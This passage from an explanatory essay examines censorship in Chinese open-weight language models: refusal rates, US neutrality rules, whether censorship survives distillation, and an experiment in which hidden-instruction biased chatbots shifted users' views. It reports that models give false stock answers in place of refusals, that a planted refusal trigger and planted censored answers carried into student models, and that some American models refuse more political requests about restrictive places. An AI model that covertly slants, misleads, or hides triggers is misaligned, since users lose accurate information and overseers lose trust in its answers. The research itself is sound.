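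So training data can give a model a pro-government slant, but it explains refusals less convincingly. GPT-4o's answers in Chinese were friendlier to China, yet it refused none of Pan and Xu's questions, while DeepSeek refused more than a third. Models learn to decline mostly in post-training, so DeepSeek's refusals suggest a cause beyond its pretraining data.

### American models refuse too

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, makes even refusals harder to interpret. In March 2026 the Board asked eight American models and two from DeepSeek, in English, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders in ten places. Five of these places enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and five do not. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and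 14% of requests about the second.

| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The researchers ran all ten models on Google and Microsoft servers with the extra safety filters switched off, so DeepSeek's refusals probably came from the model itself, which supports the third premise. But Llama 4 Maverick shows nearly the same gap and Claude Sonnet 4 shows a larger one, and neither Meta nor Anthropic had to satisfy a Chinese regulator. A developer who trains a model to avoid putting people at risk could produce this pattern without wanting to protect any government. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to make a flyer about Xi cited that kind of risk, though models' explanations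 of their own behaviour are unreliable. The Board says it cannot determine the cause.

None of these studies tested the third premise directly by putting the same political questions to a Chinese model before and after post-training. The law gives companies a strong reason to use post-training for political ends, and the refusals are consistent with companies doing so, but how much of the difference comes from alignment is still unknown.

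### The objection that everyone imposes values

A sceptic can accept the whole inference and still ask why it matters, since every developer builds in some values if neutrality is impossible. The US government also makes demands about those values. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which a December 2025 memo from the White House budget office turned into two principles for buying language models. The first is truth-seeking. The second, as worded by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), is that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and that developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments", unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

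Agencies must enforce both principles when they buy models, as a letter from the Department of Energy (2026) confirms. The memo also tells them to make existing contracts comply, according to GovExec (2025). By Fisher and colleagues' reasoning, no company can fully meet these requirements, and an official will have to decide which judgments count as ideological.

The reply is that the American and Chinese systems differ in compulsion, disclosure and choice. The difference in compulsion is large. An American developer that ignores the memo can lose federal business but may still sell the same model to everyone else, and Fisher and colleagues note that the First Amendment limits how far the government can dictate a company's speech. A public chatbot in China has to follow Article 4 whoever its customers are. Users in China also have less choice, because the country blocks ChatGPT and Gemini,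 as Ahmed and colleagues point out, and the domestic alternatives are subject to the same rules.

The contrast favors the United States less on disclosure. The American principle makes an exception for judgments the user can see, while China's rules require companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. But the Oversight Board finds it unclear how AI companies anywhere handle government demands. It wants companies to publish their responses to these demands, including demands that affect training, and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer.

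American pressure may not stay within procurement either. A developer might change one model for all its customers rather than maintain a federal version. Calvert (2026) reports in *Chilling Political Dissent* that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that reaches well beyond government purchases. It addresses companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions.

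### Political security as AI safety

Chinese policy treats political control as part of making AI safe. Ryan, Allen and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, trace this view in *The party's AI* (2025). Since 2017, official plans have called for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". AI safety is now also part of the Comprehensive National Security Concept, a framework that joins political, economic, technological and social risks in one system. On this view, a chatbot that spreads a banned account of 1989 has a safety fault, and training it to stop is ordinary safety work. The national standard likewise lists both subversion and discrimination among its 31 risks.

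Ryan and colleagues object that safety in this sense "serves the state rather than the individual". They accept that AI has done serious harm in democracies, for example through predictive policing and automated welfare decisions. But they attribute most of that harm to neglect or commercial pressure, and argue that the harm in China is deliberate.

That criticism fits the standard's political risks much better than its rules on discrimination and personal rights, which protect individuals as similar rules do elsewhere. The criticism also distinguishes cases by intent, which is a poor guide to the influence of training data. The Chinese state scripted its newspapers to persuade readers, but Waight and colleagues believe the effect on language models has so far been unintentional.

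## What happens when Chinese open-weight models are used abroad

People outside China can download Chinese open-weight models and build on them. Pan and Xu see two ways censorship could spread abroad. A foreign company may build an application on a Chinese model and unintentionally pass on its omissions, and people abroad who write to a model in Chinese may get biased answers. They tested models and did not study users, so both are possibilities rather than findings.

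Their example of the first route is GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen. The footnote that mentions it cites concerns about GeoGPT but no tests of its answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a more recent case. The coding company Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for basing its Composer 2 model on Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. This shows that the route exists, although people seldom ask coding tools about politically sensitive subjects such as Tiananmen.

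The second route does not need open weights, since anyone abroad can use DeepSeek's own app in Chinese. Writing in English only partly avoids censorship. Pan and Xu found that refusal rates differed much less by language than by where the model came from, although three of the four models in the CEIAS audit used far more official phrasing in Mandarin.

### Who loses, and why they may not notice

Pan and Xu expect censored answers to most harm the people who know least about Chinese politics. Someone who has only come across Liu Xiaobo's name would ask a model about him to find out who he was. They would learn nothing from a refusal, and an invented biography may be worse because they could believe it. People who already know about him may ask just to test the model, and they learn little from any answer.

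They also argue that a chatbot hides censorship better than a blocked website does. A reader who can't load a page at least knows that something is missing. A chatbot usually replies with an apology, an excuse or a false statement, any of which can pass for an ordinary limitation. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) give some support for this in *R1dacted*. They collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek-R1 censors, and in 97.3% of cases R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of openly refusing. Some of those answers are so stilted that an informed reader would spot them, so uninformed readers are again more likely to be misled.

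Censorship can also interrupt questions unrelated to politics. Pan and Xu report that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. In her interview with Truex, Pan instead described DeepSeek deleting an entire chat when the conversation reached Mao. She was helping relatives plan a visit and only wanted "the tickets and times".

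A company abroad that runs a Chinese model's weights on its own servers may still get refusals, because these can come from the weights. It does not use the original application layer, to which Pan attributes deleted chats. She told Truex that nobody knows how common such interruptions are for ordinary users or in applications built on Chinese models.

Pan had already studied how censorship cuts people off from information they wouldn't know to look for elsewhere. On 19 May 2015 China suddenly blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia, and she and Roberts compared views of 372,208 pages shortly before and after. They used traffic on the neighbouring days to separate readers who had followed links from the homepage from those who had looked for a page themselves. About 42% of the lost views came from readers who had found pages by chance through the homepage. Mainland readers had mostly looked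 for entertainment and science, and had come across politics and history by accident.

Those estimates rest on a few hours of traffic, and a chatbot has no homepage where users can come across topics they weren't looking for. The closest equivalent is an answer that mentions something the user didn't ask about. A model that avoids discussing protests would presumably leave them out of a general history of a city, and the user would then have no reason to ask about them.

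### How many people use the models

The scale of the problem depends on how widely the models are used, which is hard to measure because anyone can run an open-weight model without telling its developer. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and its DigiChina project, relies mainly on data from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* adds figures on apps and business subscriptions.

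| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Hugging Face downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | China 17.1%, United States 15.8% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Share of new modified models on Hugging Face with a Chinese base, September 2025 | 63% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Chinese apps among the 50 most used generative AI apps, August 2025 | 22, of which 19 had most of their users outside China | ChinaFile |
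| US businesses subscribed to DeepSeek, in data from the financial firm Ramp | 0.1% | ChinaFile |

The last row need not contradict the others, because Ramp's figure covers subscriptions and so misses companies that run free weights on their own servers. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one person may download a model ten times and never use it, while one download may serve a million customers. The app figures include products that may have nothing to do with open weights.

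All of these counts are from 2025, and this market changes a lot in a year. The best evidence of the models' reach may be individual decisions. For example, Meinhardt and colleagues report that Singapore's national AI programme chose to build its main language model on Qwen3.

Many of these users don't seem to mind the censorship. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses use models for business problems, and that customers are more likely to ask where their order is than to ask about Taiwan. Yaqiu Wang, a researcher on free expression at the University of Chicago, replied that censorship also shapes a model's training and so "inevitably" affects its reliability on other subjects. She gave no measurements, and Pan told Truex that Chinese models do very well in many fields. Pan has a narrower worry, that politics can appear where nobody expects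 it. No one has counted how often this happens.

### What survives download and distillation

A company that downloads a Chinese model may then distill it, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs, usually to get a smaller and cheaper model. Censorship in the first model's weights may or may not carry over to the second.

Naseh and colleagues tested it with their 10,030 questions. They had gathered candidates from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, dropped any that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe, and kept only those that R1 censored. R1's rate is therefore 100% because of how they selected the questions, and the other rates apply only to questions that R1 censored.

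| Model | Relation to R1 | Censored answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Used to select the questions | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Contributed to R1's training | 13.4% |
| Four Qwen models | Distilled from R1 by DeepSeek | 0.26% to 0.30% |
| Two Llama models | Distilled from R1 by DeepSeek | 0.15% and 0.25% |
| QwQ-32B | Separate model from Alibaba | 0.13% (clear refusals only) |

Naseh and colleagues found almost none of R1's censorship in the models that DeepSeek distilled from it. Ko cites their study for the claim that R1's censorship "transfers to models distilled from it", but the results for DeepSeek's own distilled models suggest the opposite. Most of the few censored answers concerned Tiananmen, and the researchers think some censored answers may have accidentally ended up in the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for distillation. They counted only refusals and stock answers,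 so they could have missed a milder slant.

Ko's claim does fit a second experiment in the same study. Naseh and colleagues took 1,000 ordinary distillation examples, added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. With 30 added answers, the model censored its responses to 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82%, or 98.5% if all ten were the same refusal. The censorship also spread to other political topics, but scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a company that checked only those scores would have missed it.

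In July 2026 the American company CTGT reported that censorship had not passed from DeepSeek V4 Flash to a model trained on its outputs. According to Albergotti, CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a question about China with a similar one that didn't mention it, and used models from four American developers to grade the answers. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the model trained on its outputs answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

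CTGT has a commercial interest in this result. It sells distilled models to companies in regulated industries, and its founder, Cyril Gorlla, complains that fear of inherited censorship holds such customers back. The company says the models it sells do not use Chinese models. The study covers only one pair of models and does not establish why the censorship did not carry over.

A likely reason is the training data. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, Gorlla, posting as cgorlla, explained that DeepSeek was the teacher for finance tasks and the student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The student kept the political behaviour of its American base. If the finance examples contained no censored answers about politics, there were none for it to copy. The same explanation covers both of Naseh and colleagues' results. DeepSeek's distilled models were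 trained on few censored answers or none, while the Taiwan model was trained on up to 30, so the two studies conflict much less than they seem to.

How a model is distilled may matter too. A student model can learn from the text its teacher model writes, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word, which carry much more information. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that a planted habit of refusing when a trigger appeared passed to the student only weakly through text, but substantially more through probabilities. A planted trigger is not the same as political censorship, but anyone who holds a model's weights can read all of these probabilities, so open release makes it easier to use the riskier method.

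None of this helps a company that uses a Chinese model without further training. Such training can reduce censorship, but only if someone knows the censorship is there and cares enough to act.

### Whether a slanted model changes minds

Pan also co-authored *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on how biased models affect their users. The experiment randomly assigned 299 Americans (150 Republicans and 149 Democrats) to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, created with hidden instructions. Participants did not know that the model might be biased. In each of two tasks, they exchanged between three and twenty messages with it, and about five on average.

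In the first task, people gave their opinions on obscure subjects before and after a chat. One subject was covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Democrats who talked to the conservative model became more favourable to conservative causes than Democrats who talked to the neutral one. Their odds of a larger shift in that direction were about 2.7 times as high (a coefficient of 0.98). Republicans who talked to the liberal model moved the other way (−0.79). Some combinations had no clear effect, including the liberal model on causes that liberals already support.

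In the second task, participants played a mayor who had to divide money among four services, and could revise the split after discussing it with the model. The largest average changes, in percentage points of the budget, came when the model opposed the participant's party:

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
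| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Only 54% of people who used a biased model recognised the bias, and those who did seemed to shift as much as the rest, though the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. People who said they knew more about AI than most shifted somewhat less on a few measures, though this is a correlation in a small group.

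The experiment is only indirect evidence about Chinese models, because Fisher and colleagues told a model to argue for one side, which is different from refusing to answer or leaving things out. The closest parallel is that all three versions of the model used similar persuasive techniques but stressed different considerations, such as security or fairness. A model that keeps to approved themes could have a similar effect. The study also covered one country and one model that is now old, and it measured opinions immediately after the chat.

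Pan has since become doubtful about such effects. She told Truex that she is less worried about persuasion than many people are, because she isn't sure experimental effects will "pan out in the wild". In a real election, voters have limited attention and hear from many sources, and rival parties all use the same tools.

That argument depends on competition between sources. It is convincing for a presidential race, but less convincing when someone asks a single chatbot about an imprisoned writer they have never heard of, because nobody is campaigning to correct the chatbot's answer. Pan and Xu's concern about uninformed users can therefore be valid even if chatbots turn out to have little effect on votes.

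### Why Pan welcomes open weights

Despite the paper's warning about foreign applications, Pan told Truex it was "good news" that Chinese companies release their models' weights. Once the weights are public, people can alter a model to offset some of its political constraints and use it for their own purposes. If every Chinese model were closed, the companies would control how the models behave, and no one else could undo any changes made to comply with the government.

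She sees concentration as the greater danger. She argued that if people come to rely on a few models both to write and to learn about the world, whoever controls those models will have a great deal of influence. In the same interview, Roberts compared this to the era of a few television channels, which governments found easy to co-opt.

Pan's optimism and the paper's warning are compatible, because the optimism applies to people who can alter a model and the warning to people who only use it. A programmer with the weights has more freedom than a customer of a closed service. Someone using a travel app built on the same weights cannot alter the model, may not know which model is answering, and depends on the programmer to have checked it.

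Her hope also has a practical limit that she did not discuss with Truex. As Meinhardt and colleagues point out, many people will use open-weight models through the developers' own apps and interfaces, and those users get the developers' controls along with the model.

### Bans, closed releases and testing

Most of the restrictions that ChinaFile describes concern data and security. Several US federal agencies and state governments have barred employees from using DeepSeek on official devices, and Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic and Taiwan have similar rules. These measures make sense for an app that sends personal data to China, but they are much less relevant to weights that an American company runs on its own machines.

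A wider limit on Chinese open models was under discussion in Washington when CTGT published its results, and Albergotti reports a debate inside the Trump administration over their risks. According to Gorlla, officials fear that heavy use of the models could gradually draw American society towards Beijing's view of the world. They also worry about hidden backdoors that could extract users' information, though no one has produced solid evidence of any. Jane Horvath, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn and formerly Apple's chief privacy officer, said that CTGT's research "calls into question whether it makes sense to ban these models".

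One pair of models is a weak basis for a national policy, and the result doesn't show what happens when companies use DeepSeek without distilling it. A ban justified by censorship would also be imprecise, because a rule based on country of origin would treat two versions of a model alike even if one censors much more than the other. QwQ-32B almost never refused Naseh and colleagues' questions when they ran it themselves, while Alibaba's web version of the same model was much stricter.

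Beijing could also cut off the supply of new models, though it could not recall the copies that people already have. Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign of this in December 2025, but they warn that a serious accident or security threat could lead the government to restrict open releases quickly. For now it has reasons to support them, because free models help China present itself as a generous partner to poorer countries. The state cannot control what foreigners do with the weights, but ChinaFile found no clear indication that this worries officials.

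Testing a model before deployment is a more precise response than banning it. The evidence on reuse suggests testing the finished product in every language it will support, because distillation, further training and filters can each change what a model says about politics. The tests also need to check the content of answers, because R1 gives an official line far more often than it refuses to answer.

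Pan's recommendations are modest. She and Xu offer their 145 questions as a benchmark for future research. She suggests, with Fisher and colleagues, teaching people more about AI, though the evidence for this is the weak correlation in their experiment. The neutrality paper adds the idea of a label that discloses a model's leanings. She does not call for a ban on Chinese models in either the paper with Xu or the interview with Truex.
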